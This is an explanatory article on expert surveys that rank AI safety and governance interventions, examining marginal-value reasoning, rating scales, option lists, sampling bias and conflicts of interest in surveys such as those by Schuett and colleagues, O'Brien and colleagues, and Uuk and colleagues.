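# Expert Surveys That Rank AI Safety and Governance Interventions

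## What it means to rank interventions by marginal value

In expert surveys of AI safety priorities, researchers, policy specialists and funders judge which interventions would do most to make artificial intelligence safer. Interventions include branches of technical research, laws and advocacy campaigns. Since 2022 several groups have run such surveys, mostly to help foundations decide what to fund and newcomers decide what to work on.

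According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. As this funding grows, someone has to decide where each additional million dollars goes.

Decades of work on HIV, malaria and tuberculosis give a fair idea of how many lives more health spending would save, but AI safety has no such record. The gravest harms it aims to prevent have not happened, so nobody can count how many of them a grant averted, and years may pass between a research paper and any change in how a company builds its models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on emerging AI risks as robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity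 vulnerabilities, but much less certain elsewhere. In *Expert Survey*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) list uncertainty about which research offers "the greatest risk reduction per marginal dollar" among the things holding the field back. The careers charity 80,000 Hours writes in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* that when progress depends on techniques that do not exist yet, people usually have to score a problem by judgement, "ideally based on a survey of expert opinion".

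### Total, average and marginal value

The total value of an area is all the good that the spending on it has done, and its average value is that total divided by the amount spent. Its marginal value is the good that the next unit of money or effort would do, given what others already spend there. A funder deciding where to give another million dollars needs to know the marginal value, because an area with a high total or average value may not be where new money would do the most good.

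An area's total value and its marginal value can differ because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so returns diminish. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for areas made up of many disparate problems, such as a research field. He argued that, over a reasonable range, benefits grow with the logarithm of the resources invested, so each doubling of spending adds about the same amount of good. If x is the spending so far in millions of dollars and a measures how much the area matters, the total value is a·ln(x). The slope of that curve, a/x, is roughly the value of spending one million dollars more.

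Suppose area A is five times as important as area B and has already received twenty times as much funding.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Importance (a) | 100 | 20 |
| Spent so far (x, in $ million) | 200 | 10 |
| Total value, a·ln(x) | 530 | 46 |
| Average value per million | 2.65 | 4.6 |
| Value of the next million, about a/x | 0.5 | 2 |

A has far more total value than B, but the next million would do four times as much good in B. A funder who expected another million in A to buy 2.65 units, the average for each past million, would get less than a fifth of that.

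B keeps its lead only until it receives another $30 million. Its spending is then $40 million, and its marginal value equals A's (20/40 = 100/200). From there the best plan is to split new money five to one in favour of A, in proportion to importance. A marginal ranking therefore depends on current spending, and it may soon be out of date in a field where one funder expects to nearly triple its giving within a year.

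The result also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Cotton-Barratt expects the logarithmic rule to fail at the very start of a field, where returns may be higher, and at the very end, where they may be lower. He cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in young ones. Cotton-Barratt adds that it is unclear how well a count of contributors tracks progress. If a·√x replaces a·ln(x) and the other numbers stay the same, the next million is worth about 3.5 in A and 3.1 in B, which reverses their order. AI safety is a young field, and nobody knows which curve describes it, so two experts who agree on how much an area matters and how much money it has can still disagree about where the next grant should go.

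The marginal value of funding research also depends on timing, because somebody will probably do the work later if it goes unfunded today. Cotton-Barratt points out that the average value of research would be the right figure only if research not done now could never be done later. Otherwise, a grant makes the research happen sooner, and its value is the extra progress in the field in the meantime.

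Survey designers do not always ask for marginal value. In *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked respondents to value various goods in units of one additional technical alignment researcher, a graduate of a training programme such as MATS. He told them to picture this person "at the center, not the margin", meaning a typical graduate. One commenter objected that the marginal graduate, the person admitted when the programme adds a place, is worse than the median one, so a high value for the typical graduate does not show that the programme should get more money. Another commenter, who spoke for the programme, thought the gap was smaller than it looks because mentors choose by their own criteria and seldom compete for the same people, so a bigger intake does not simply add the next-best applicants from a single ranking.

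Margins also differ between funders, which a single ranking of areas "on the margin" does not capture. Coefficient Giving writes in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it can typically point outside donors to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant of Good Ventures, its largest funding partner. Some of these opportunities lie outside what Good Ventures chooses to support. The value of others depends on who funds them. A right-of-centre policy group benefits from having right-of-centre donors, and a group that wants only a minority of its income from Good Ventures can accept roughly one more dollar from Good Ventures for each dollar it raises elsewhere.

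An intervention's marginal value can also differ for money and labour. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. An area short of skilled staff can benefit little from another million dollars but greatly from another researcher.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Few people can estimate a marginal value outright, so it helps to break it into parts. The standard breakdown has three. Importance is how much would be gained if someone solved the problem; tractability is how much progress extra resources would buy; neglectedness is how few resources the problem already receives. 80,000 Hours, which calls the first two scale and solvability, defines them so that they multiply. *Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the framework, sets them out as ratios:

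good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The middle terms cancel. In the example above, one more million raises spending by 0.5 per cent in area A and by 10 per cent in area B. Each extra per cent is worth about 1 unit of good in A and 0.2 in B, so the extra million again produces about 0.5 units in A and 2 in B. Importance and tractability together make up the a in a/x, and neglectedness is the 1/x.

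All three factors have to be present, because low tractability can cancel out a problem's scale and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which accounts for almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Only a tiny number of institutes work on its causes, but many scientists believe the problem is very hard to solve.

The essay criticises 80,000 Hours for giving neglectedness too much weight. That could happen if returns follow a square root instead of a logarithm. Under logarithmic returns, a given percentage increase in spending does the same amount of good whatever the size of the field, so neglectedness can be assessed on its own. Under square-root returns, the same percentage increase does more good in a larger field, which offsets part of a small field's advantage. 80,000 Hours itself cautions that neglect is a good sign only when others have passed over a problem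 for bad reasons. Existing effort is also hard to count. Little money goes directly to preventing the causes of ageing, for example, but much ordinary biomedical research helps indirectly. 80,000 Hours counts only the direct effort and accounts for the rest by giving the problem a lower solvability score.

Survey writers often leave out neglectedness, and they lose nothing by doing so if they word the tractability question well. 80,000 Hours defines solvability as the share of a problem that a *doubling* of effort would solve. O'Brien and colleagues instead asked whether a fixed sum, about $10 million in additional funding over two years, would bring significant, measurable advances. The answer already reflects how crowded the area is, because $10 million makes a much bigger difference in a small field than in a large one. Multiplying by neglectedness afterwards would count crowdedness twice,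 an error that 80,000 Hours warns is easy to make with the informal version of its framework.

### From judgements to numbers

Most surveyors turn opinions into a ranking with a rating scale, a set of ordered answers converted into numbers. O'Brien and colleagues offered five answers, from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", scored 1 to 5. They averaged the scores for each research area, then multiplied mean importance by mean tractability to get what they call a promise score.

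Survey ratings show the order of the answers much better than the size of the differences between them. O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents how much they agreed that solving an area's problems "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm". Someone who is certain that area C would reduce the risk just enough to count as significant, and that area D would reduce it ten times as much, should strongly agree in both cases and give both areas a 5. The scale therefore largely measures confidence that solving an area's problems would reduce the risk significantly.

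Real differences in marginal value can be far larger than five to one. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending on global health at about $300 billion and spending against factory farming at under $100 million, a gap of more than a thousandfold on neglectedness alone. It therefore scores on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much and adding scores is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. An ordinary agreement scale doesn't specify how much value a point represents, so a half-point gap between two mean ratings might reflect a trivial or an enormous difference. The means alone also don't show whether respondents agreed with each other.

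Other scales record whether respondents want an area to get more or fewer resources. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), attendees of a summit on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) rated whether their community should direct more or fewer resources to each of several areas "on the current margin", from "Much less" (−2) to "Much more" (+2). This comes closer to answering the funder's question, but the scale doesn't measure how much more an area should get. For an area that receives $5 million a year, "much more" could be a single large grant.

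### Levels of option

A ranking also depends on what kind of item is being ranked. Risks are the broadest kind. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged 24 risks under two assumptions, first that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and then that they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce harm. Comparing the two sets of judgements gives some idea of what such efforts might achieve together, but a funder can't use it to decide which of them to pay for.

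The level below risks consists of what the think tank Rethink Priorities calls intermediate goals. Its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* defines an intermediate goal as "more specific and directly actionable" than something like reducing the risk of an existential AI accident, but less so than a particular intervention. (The survey uses "intervention" more narrowly than is common.) Its examples come from global health and development, and include better or cheaper malaria vaccines and higher literacy in Sub-Saharan Africa. Neither is a project that someone could fund immediately, but each narrows the search for one.

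Research areas, such as monitoring AI agents, are at a similar level on the technical side. Organisations come next, and single grants are at the bottom. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that would draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

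Ranking risks does not settle how to rank interventions, because the most severe risk may be one that nobody knows how to reduce, and a single intervention may affect several risks. Ranking areas does not settle how to rank proposals either, because proposals within an area vary in quality. Suppose the next million spent in area B is worth 2 on average, because half the proposals are worth 4 and half are worth nothing. If a strong team in lower-ranked area A offers a proposal worth 3, the funder should choose it over half of B's proposals. One respondent to the summit survey made a similar distinction within fieldbuilding, rating work that brings in experienced people who could lead organisations far above work aimed at juniors, and said the whole question depended on who was giving the money and how.

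Differences in how broadly options are defined also distort a list. 80,000 Hours notes that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to outscore broad ones. In its example, "combating malaria" looks more pressing than "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. A list that includes both a precise technique and a whole discipline therefore favors the technique, and whoever drafts the list can raise or lower an option's rank by changing how broadly it is defined.

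### The main surveys, 2022 to 2026

The surveys differ in level and in question, and some of them cover risks or general attitudes instead of interventions.

- **October–November 2022:** Rethink Priorities asked people versed in AI governance how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals.
- **2023:** Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI asked experts which safety and governance practices leading AI developers should follow.
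- **Autumn 2023:** Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 published AI researchers about AI timelines (when AI will reach given levels of capability) and about AI safety as a whole.
- **2024:** Scott Alexander asked blog readers with experience in alignment how many additional alignment researchers various other goods were worth.
- **December 2024–March 2025:** O'Brien and colleagues asked specialists to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical research.
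- **February 2026:** The summit's organisers asked attendees which risks and fields should get more or fewer resources, and which sub-fields most needed significantly more.
- **From April 2026:** The researchers behind the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) put 70 questions to national security practitioners.
- **2026:** The security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND drew on more than 20 experts to list priorities in AI security, once by importance and once by cost-effectiveness, as Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes.

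## Who is asked, and from which list of options

The people running a survey limit what its ranking can show when they choose whom to invite and which options to list. Respondents can rank only the options on that list.

### Writing the list

O'Brien and colleagues built their list for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy from existing reviews, mainly a 2024 paper by Usman Anwar and colleagues on the challenges of making large language models safe. They sorted the research into 20 categories containing 105 areas. The category "scalable oversight", for instance, covers ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. One of its five areas is debate, in which models criticise each other's reasoning and a human judges the arguments.

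O'Brien and colleagues listed only technical areas that concerned a model or its immediate surroundings, such as the hardware it runs on or the tools that monitor it. They left out governance because they wanted to compare interventions of one kind. A funder therefore cannot use their ranking to choose between research on monitoring AI agents and a campaign for a new law.

In October and November 2024, the authors discussed the draft one-on-one with about 15 specialists, who suggested additions, removals and rewordings. The authors decided which suggestions to accept, and they acknowledge that their judgement may have biased the selection. After a pilot with a small group in December, they clarified the rating scales and the descriptions of the areas.

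Respondents still proposed 16 research directions that the list lacked. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) surveyed experts on 50 statements about what leading AI developers should do, drawn from developers' existing practices and announced plans, proposals in the literature, and conversations with experts. Respondents suggested another 50 practices. Some were variations on the original statements, and all but two were mentioned by only one person. The other respondents did not rate these suggestions, so we don't know how they would have ranked.

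Areas can also drop out after the survey. O'Brien and colleagues excluded any area with two or fewer ratings for importance or for tractability, which removed 29 of the 105. This cut every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, and everything on AI systems other than language models, such as robots. It also cut research on preventing AI from concentrating power, a subject close to the risk that attendees of the 2026 summit most wanted to see get more resources. The excluded areas have no rank, and their absence from the remaining 76 means only that too few people rated them.

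The top-ranked area, forecasting which new capabilities will emerge as models grow, had only three ratings for importance. With one fewer, the cut-off would have excluded it along with the other 29 areas.

O'Brien and colleagues had spread their invitations roughly evenly across the categories, and in February 2025 they approached 45 more experts in categories with few answers, but responses remained uneven. Among respondents who described their background, 84 per cent came from machine learning or computer science, and the authors suspect that this favoured topics popular in those fields. The wording may also have contributed. The importance question defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact, and a researcher who studies unfair lending decisions or leaks of personal data could easily have concluded that the survey was not meant for them.

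### Splitting and merging options

A narrow option can score higher than the broad one it belongs to, as malaria does compared with global health, but it can also score lower. In O'Brien and colleagues' category on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, testing and applying the methods ranked 13th of 76 areas, theoretical foundations ranked 55th, and the analysis of individual features and circuits inside a network ranked 60th. A single entry called "interpretability" would probably have ranked near the middle, and a funder could not have seen these differences.

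Splitting a subject that respondents rate highly into six entries can also let it fill six of the top ten places, where a single entry could fill only one. O'Brien and colleagues stress that six of their top ten areas centre on evaluating dangerous capabilities. Respondents clearly rated this work highly, but the count also depends on how finely the researchers had divided it.

When respondents pick favourites instead of rating everything, splitting a subject into several options can make it look less popular. The summit's organisers let each attendee choose up to three of 14 sub-fields. Suppose 30 per cent of attendees would pick technical research if it were a single option. If the organisers split it into three branches and each of these attendees picks only one, the branches average 10 per cent each, and technical research seems to have lost two thirds of its support. Attendees could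 prevent this by choosing all three branches, but they would then have no choices left for other sub-fields. Some attendees objected to how the organisers had divided risks and fields. One wanted a separate category for a slowdown or pause in AI development and would have given it "much more". Another thought that digital sentience belonged under "better futures" work, which the organisers had listed separately.

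Surveyors can change a ranking by merging options after the experts have scored them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the agenda from Irregular and RAND, began with 60 possible projects that emerged from interviews. Workshop participants added ideas and the researchers removed duplicates, which left 68 projects to be scored. By the published scores, 19 of them made the top ten for importance, cost-effectiveness or both. Three of the 19 dealt with sharing information about threats and incidents, so the researchers merged them into one, which left 17. That made room for an 18th priority, and they added the project in eleventh place for cost-effectiveness, government-supported background checks for people with access to sensitive AI systems.

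Their measure of cost-effectiveness is particularly sensitive to how broadly an option is defined, because it divides by the number of existing efforts plus one. Suppose a project with four existing efforts is split into two projects with two efforts each. If experts judge each half to be as important and as difficult as the whole, the divisor falls from 5 to 3, and each half scores two thirds higher than the whole did.

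### Invitations and answers

None of these surveys used a random sample of experts. Schuett and colleagues chose sectors, then organisations within each sector, then individuals within each organisation, and finally added some experts from outside those organisations. They call this a purposive sample, meaning that they picked people for their knowledge, though they also considered who would be available and willing. O'Brien and colleagues started from their own list of options, which cited a few example papers for each area. They invited each paper's first author, some of the co-authors, and other experts found through literature searches and recommendations, so their choice of options largely determined who would judge them. Gekker and colleagues recruited through professional networks and direct outreach.

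| Survey | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2022 | 229 | 107 | 47% |
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | 92 | 51 | 55% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 2024–25 | 515 | 53 | 10% |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | not given | 59 who agreed to publication | unknown |
| Gekker and colleagues, first interviews | 30 | 5 | 17% |
| Gekker and colleagues, workshop scoring importance | not given | 14 | unknown |
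| Gekker and colleagues, interviews scoring effort | about 20 | 7 | about 35% |

The much larger survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues had a response rate of 15 per cent. Scott Alexander's survey of blog readers had no invitation list, so it has no response rate. O'Brien and colleagues' 10 per cent may be slightly too high, because their respondents were anonymous and some invitees may have forwarded the link to people who were not on the list.

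A low response rate biases the results only if the people who don't respond hold different views from those who do. The error in an average is the share of invitees who did not respond, multiplied by the difference between the average views of respondents and non-respondents. If that difference were half a point on a five-point scale, the published average would be off by about 0.22 points at Schuett and colleagues' response rate and about 0.45 at O'Brien and colleagues' rate. In a ranking where neighbouring areas are often a tenth of a point apart or less, either error could change the order, unless it shifted every area in the same direction by about the same amount.

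Some findings would hold even if everyone who didn't answer had disagreed. About 50 of Schuett and colleagues' 51 respondents agreed that developers should assess a model's risks before deploying it. They would still be a majority of the 92 people invited if the other 41 had all disagreed. No finding in O'Brien and colleagues' data could pass this test, because 462 invitees didn't answer.

Schuett and colleagues' higher response rate doesn't show that they had the better sample. They say their invitation list was probably biased towards experts they already knew, and people are more likely to answer somebody they know. Questionnaire length probably doesn't explain the gap, because their median respondent took 11 minutes, while O'Brien and colleagues asked for about ten minutes per category and let respondents answer on only one. A surveyor who writes to strangers in neglected fields will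 usually get fewer replies but may still hear a wider range of views. Schuett and colleagues recommend that future surveys include junior researchers and people from fields such as safety engineering, aviation and nuclear power, most of whom would presumably be strangers to the surveyors.

### Experts who rate their own field

O'Brien and colleagues told respondents on the opening page that the results would help guide funders, then asked them to rate the areas they knew best. Many respondents must have been judging whether their own line of work should get another $10 million. The researchers could not check how much this inflated the scores, because the survey was anonymous. They hoped that having everyone rate areas within their own expertise would at least make the bias uniform.

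A bias that raised every area's average by half a point would do little damage, because the ranking would stay the same. But I doubt it is safe to assume that experts in every field favour their own area equally. An area rated by three people who all work on it could get a larger boost than one rated by ten people from neighbouring specialisms.

Specialists also do not always favor their own subject. Only respondents who said the category on the general theory of deep learning matched their expertise could rate the areas in it, and they put three of those areas in the last three places of the whole ranking.

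Asking everybody about everything avoids some of this bias, but then people have to judge things they know little about. Schuett and colleagues required an answer to 30 of their 50 statements, but allowed "I don't know" as a reply. A quarter of respondents gave that reply about enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for handling risks, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that many did not know what it was. Some respondents also still had a stake in the answers, as 25 worked at the AI companies whose conduct the survey was about. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a better remedy for future surveys, which is to ask respondents which field they work in and use this in the analysis, so that readers can compare what insiders and outsiders think of the same area.

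### The dispute over the summit survey

The survey of attendees at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security drew an objection about sampling. The organisers described their respondents as leaders and key thinkers in the communities working on existential risk and AI safety. A commenter named Jan replied that the organisers had invited people partly because they held particular views, which he associated with effective altruism and two of its hubs, the Constellation research centre in Berkeley and the Trajan House office in Oxford. He guessed that this group represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

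Jan also thought that the organisers had primed their respondents. Before the summit, attendees could read memos by other participants. The organisers' reading list included several widely read memos by prominent people that argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or group uses AI to seize power. Attendees then said in the survey that this risk deserved more resources. In Jan's view, the exercise mostly amplified existing views and presented the result as agreement among leaders.

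The organisers accepted that a summit on existential risk selects for people who worry about it. They replied that they had highlighted some memos at the beginning but soon ranked them by attendees' votes. Memos about the risks of AI that does what its owners want did well in the voting, while some of the highlighted ones did less well. The organisers also thought it likely that many attendees had answered the survey before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though they lacked complete data on this.

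This reply weakens the priming objection but doesn't settle it. Not all the highlighted memos did well, which suggests that highlighting a memo wasn't enough to win people over. But the votes can't show whether attendees arrived with their views on AI-enabled takeover or picked them up from the memos. The organisers could find out more by comparing answers submitted before the memos were available with later ones, though people who answer early may differ in other ways from people who answer late.

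On selection, Jan has the better of the argument. Another commenter pointed out that plenty of people who worry about existential risk do not belong to the group Jan described, so the summit's theme does not explain their absence. This commenter named five other clusters:

- people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who tend to be very pessimistic about AI
- supporters of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to development
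- academic machine learning researchers
- researchers who focus on society and on interactions between many AI systems
- people around the AI company Anthropic

One attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. Both this estimate and Jan's 30 per cent are guesses, so neither could be used to reweight the results, but the mix of attendees might still matter considerably. If two clusters hold opposite views, scored +1 and −1, a summit with 70 per cent of attendees from one cluster and the rest from the other would average +0.4 or −0.4, depending on which cluster is the majority.

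The commenter who listed the clusters worried less about invitations than about averaging. Only a few people shape the thinking in each cluster, and a gathering as large as the summit mixes their answers with those of many others. The commenter proposed checking whether the strongest critics of the consensus in each cluster were invited. This would be a good test of whether a summit includes dissenting views, but a survey of the most prominent critics would not measure how common their views are.

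Other researchers have had trouble reaching the same people. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) sought interviewees who had diverse opinions and backgrounds, were senior, and were easy to find, and it included nobody from MIRI.

### Commercial interests

Gekker and colleagues disclose a more direct conflict of interest. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming (simulated attacks that look for weaknesses), model evaluations, security assessments and audits to AI companies and governments. Two of them co-founded Irregular and own shares in it. The paper recommends specifications for top-tier red-teaming, protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies, public-private partnerships to invest in security, and wider security standards. According to the disclosure, all of these match Irregular's services and could expand its market. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded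 Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and the paper's chapter on agents could help sell those tools.

Fourteen workshop participants scored importance and seven other experts scored effort, so the authors with these interests did not simply vote for their own products. Irregular's researchers had more influence over the rest of the study. They helped design the interviews and the workshop, and with RAND's researchers they drew up the initial list, wrote some of the sections and reviewed the others. A company that sells audits will naturally think of audits when it lists what is needed, even if it is trying to be fair.

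To manage the conflict, the authors put the paper through RAND's quality assurance process. The independent reviewers had no financial interest in the affected organisations and read the full disclosure before they began. RAND asked them whether anything in the interviews, workshop or scoring could systematically favour the authors with conflicts, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. Reviewers can catch a slanted scoring rule, but they would find it much harder to notice that a good option was missing from the list. The disclosure describes the questions but not the reviewers' conclusions.

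## Surveys that ask whether a measure should be taken

In an endorsement survey, experts say whether each measure should be taken. They read a statement such as "AI companies should do X" and mark how strongly they agree. They rate each statement separately, so they can strongly agree with all of them. The researchers then rank the statements by their average scores.

Schuett and colleagues ran the main survey of this kind in April and May 2023. They scored answers from −2 for "strongly disagree" to +2 for "strongly agree" and left "I don't know" out of the averages. One statement was that companies should avoid capability jumps, meaning that they should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones. It was optional, and 37 of the 51 respondents answered it. Eight strongly agreed, 13 somewhat agreed, 6 were neutral, 4 somewhat disagreed, 2 strongly disagreed and 4 didn't know.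 The mean is therefore

(8 × 2 + 13 × 1 + 6 × 0 + 4 × −1 + 2 × −2) ÷ 33 = 0.64

which put the statement 49th out of 50.

### Fifty statements and few objections

Even that statement had more supporters than opponents, as did the other 49. Schuett and colleagues collected 2,285 ratings. On average, 85.2 per cent of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6 per cent disagreed. The mean score across all statements was 1.39. Only one statement, that companies should notify each other before deploying powerful models, lacked majority support.

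| Rank | What companies should do | Mean | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess risks before deployment | 1.90 | 98% | 0% |
| 2 | Test models for dangerous capabilities | 1.88 | 98% | 0% |
| 3= | Commission third-party audits of models | 1.80 | 98% | 2% |
| 3= | Restrict how people can use powerful models | 1.80 | 98% | 0% |
| 5 | Commission external red teams | 1.76 | 98% | 2% |
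| 46 | Notify a state body before deployment | 0.90 | 73% | 10% |
| 47 | Notify parties whom a model will harm | 0.89 | 56% | 6% |
| 48 | Let rival companies' researchers examine models | 0.72 | 59% | 15% |
| 49 | Avoid capability jumps | 0.64 | 57% | 16% |
| 50 | Notify other companies before deployment | 0.44 | 42% | 13% |

Avoiding capability jumps drew the most disagreement, 16.2 per cent, but notifying other companies had the lowest mean because so many people were neutral about it. A statement with a fairly high mean can also draw more disagreement than one with a similar mean. Seven people disagreed with the statement that companies should not open-source powerful models unless they can show it is safe (mean 1.25), while only one disagreed with the statement that they should avoid creating hype (mean 1.18).

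### Why the order means little near the top

When most people choose the highest answer on a scale for several measures, they cannot show which measure they prefer. Statisticians call this a ceiling effect. In this survey, 56 per cent of all answers were "strongly agree", as were 82 per cent of answers to the ten highest-ranked statements.

The order at the top therefore depends on a few people's answers. Restrictions on use and external red teams each had 42 strong agreements and 8 weaker ones. The one remaining answer was neutral for restrictions and "strongly disagree" for red teams, which accounts for the whole gap between restrictions in third place and red teams in fifth. The gap between first place and tenth, reporting safety incidents, is 0.18 points, less than twice its standard error if the two averages are treated as independent. Because the same people rated both statements, a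 person-by-person comparison might separate them better, but a funder shouldn't read much into a difference of nine places. The 1.46-point gap between first and last is far too large to result from a few answers.

Respondents also didn't have to give anything up. Forty-nine of the 51 agreed that "a significant fraction" of a company's employees should work on safety rather than capabilities, and nobody disagreed. Someone with 5 per cent of staff in mind could agree as strongly as someone with 50 per cent in mind. Likewise, 92 per cent agreed that companies should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. Because each respondent decides what counts as sufficient, someone who would have paused in 2023 could give the same answer as someone who would pause only when disaster was imminent.

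Disagreement was more common over statements that committed companies to something specific. Besides capability jumps and scrutiny by rivals, the most contested statements concerned open-sourcing, notifying other companies, and repeating the full risk assessment whenever a company significantly updates a model. Even for these statements, respondents did not have to weigh a measure's benefits against its drawbacks. For example, they could want a company to repeat the assessment without saying how many weeks of delay it would be worth.

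### Company staff, academics and civil society

Schuett and colleagues tested whether views differed by sector or gender. They found no significant differences between men and women. Staff of the leading AI companies agreed more with the statements overall (mean 1.54) than people from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). Both gaps were statistically significant, but the sectors did not differ significantly on any single statement.

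This finding looks doubtful. The paper also lists each sector's mean for every statement, and averaged over the 50 statements these are about 1.42 for company staff, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society. On these figures, academics agreed slightly more than company staff. The headline result covers 13 academics and 13 people from civil society, while the list covers 11 of each, which might explain part of the discrepancy. It can't explain the figures for company staff, since both cover 25 of them.

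The significance test also overstates the strength of the evidence, because it must have treated each rating as a separate observation. One person could supply 50 ratings, and ratings from the same person tend to be similar. The test's statistic can't exceed the number of pairs that can be made by taking one observation from each group. Twenty-five company staff and 13 academics make 325 pairs, but the published statistic is 325,295.

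The differences on particular statements are more interesting, although none is significant and the groups are small. Company staff gave a mean score of 0.55 to notifying a state body before deployment, against 1.45 among academics and 1.00 in civil society. They were less keen on pausing when dangerous capabilities appear (1.36 against 1.91 in both other groups), but much keener on letting researchers from rival companies examine models before deployment (1.22 against 0.33 among academics and 0.17 in civil society). A larger survey could check whether company staff really prefer scrutiny by peers to oversight by governments.

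### The Unjournal's evaluation

Two years later, the Unjournal publicly reviewed the paper. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research and publishes their ratings and criticisms instead of accepting or rejecting papers (*Just Ask the Model*). Both anonymous evaluators rated the paper highly and thought it valuable for policy, according to *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (Reinstein and Pacchiardi, 2025). *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025) discloses a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation.

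The first evaluator worried that the sample favoured people who already supported strict safety norms. A good reason for this worry is that Schuett and colleagues invited people for their record in AI safety and governance, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The evaluator gave a weaker reason, that over 40 per cent of respondents worked at the companies in question. Working at an AI company is not an obvious reason to want strict rules, and company staff were the least enthusiastic group about pausing and about notifying governments.

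The second evaluator was concerned about circularity, because the researchers took some statements from what the companies already did or planned to do, and company staff then agreed with them. The results are consistent with this concern. Risk assessments before deployment and red teaming, which were already established at leading companies, scored 1.90 and 1.76. A board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team, which none of the companies appeared to have, scored between 1.29 and 1.39. But companies may instead have adopted the best practices first, which would produce the same pattern.

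The evaluators' most damaging point was about trade-offs. The first evaluator asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or third-party audits if these significantly delayed product releases. Schuett and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement, but they called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug" because standard-setters could start from practices with broad support and work out the details later. That is a fair defence of the survey as a first step towards standards, but it doesn't help a funder or regulator who can pursue only a few of the 50 practices.

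One evaluator also objected that the survey results did not easily support the paper's conclusion that companies needed to improve their risk management. The conclusion does also depend on the premise that companies lacked the recommended structures, which the researchers took from public information rather than from their respondents. Reinstein called for a follow-up survey with more care in choosing respondents and designing questions.

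### Asking what would reduce the risk

A larger survey had by then improved on the question. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures that developers of large AI models could take. Instead of asking whether companies should take each measure, they asked whether it would effectively reduce risk. Respondents answered separately for four kinds of risk named in the EU's AI Act:

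- disruption of critical sectors, such as digital infrastructure
- harm to democratic processes
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, along with other serious threats to public health and safety
- harmful bias and discrimination

Respondents could answer on a five-point scale, say they didn't know, or mark a measure "not feasible" if the science or technology behind it was too immature. They were told to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out properly and that a capable regulator supervised them. They then chose the combination of ten measures they thought would reduce risk most.

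Respondents chose third-party audits before deployment most often, with almost two thirds including them among their ten choices. Uuk and colleagues recommend eight measures, based on how often respondents chose them and how many agreed that they would work. The table gives each measure's lowest and highest agreement across the four risks.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
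| Risk assessments before deployment | 70% | 86% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66% | 75% |
| External assessment of a company's testing | 63% | 83% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62% | 87% |
| Risk-focused governance, such as a board risk committee | 59% | 79% |
| Outside limits on risk that would halt development or deployment | 51% | 78% |
| Filtering of dangerous inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% |

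The ranking of the measures depends on which column is used to sort them. When they are sorted by their highest figure, whistleblower protections fall from third place to last, audits rise from fifth to second, and filtering rises from joint last to fourth. Whistleblower protections seem to help moderately against every risk, while filtering helps a lot against some risks and much less against others.

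The experts' comments suggest why. Several thought companies could test for concrete dangers, such as help with biological weapons, more easily than for diffuse ones, such as damage to democracy. Selecting training data carefully seemed most useful against bias. Some experts thought "unlearning", which is meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, might work for something as specific as pathogen design, but many doubted it could remove a bias. A funder therefore has to decide which risk matters most before using the ratings.

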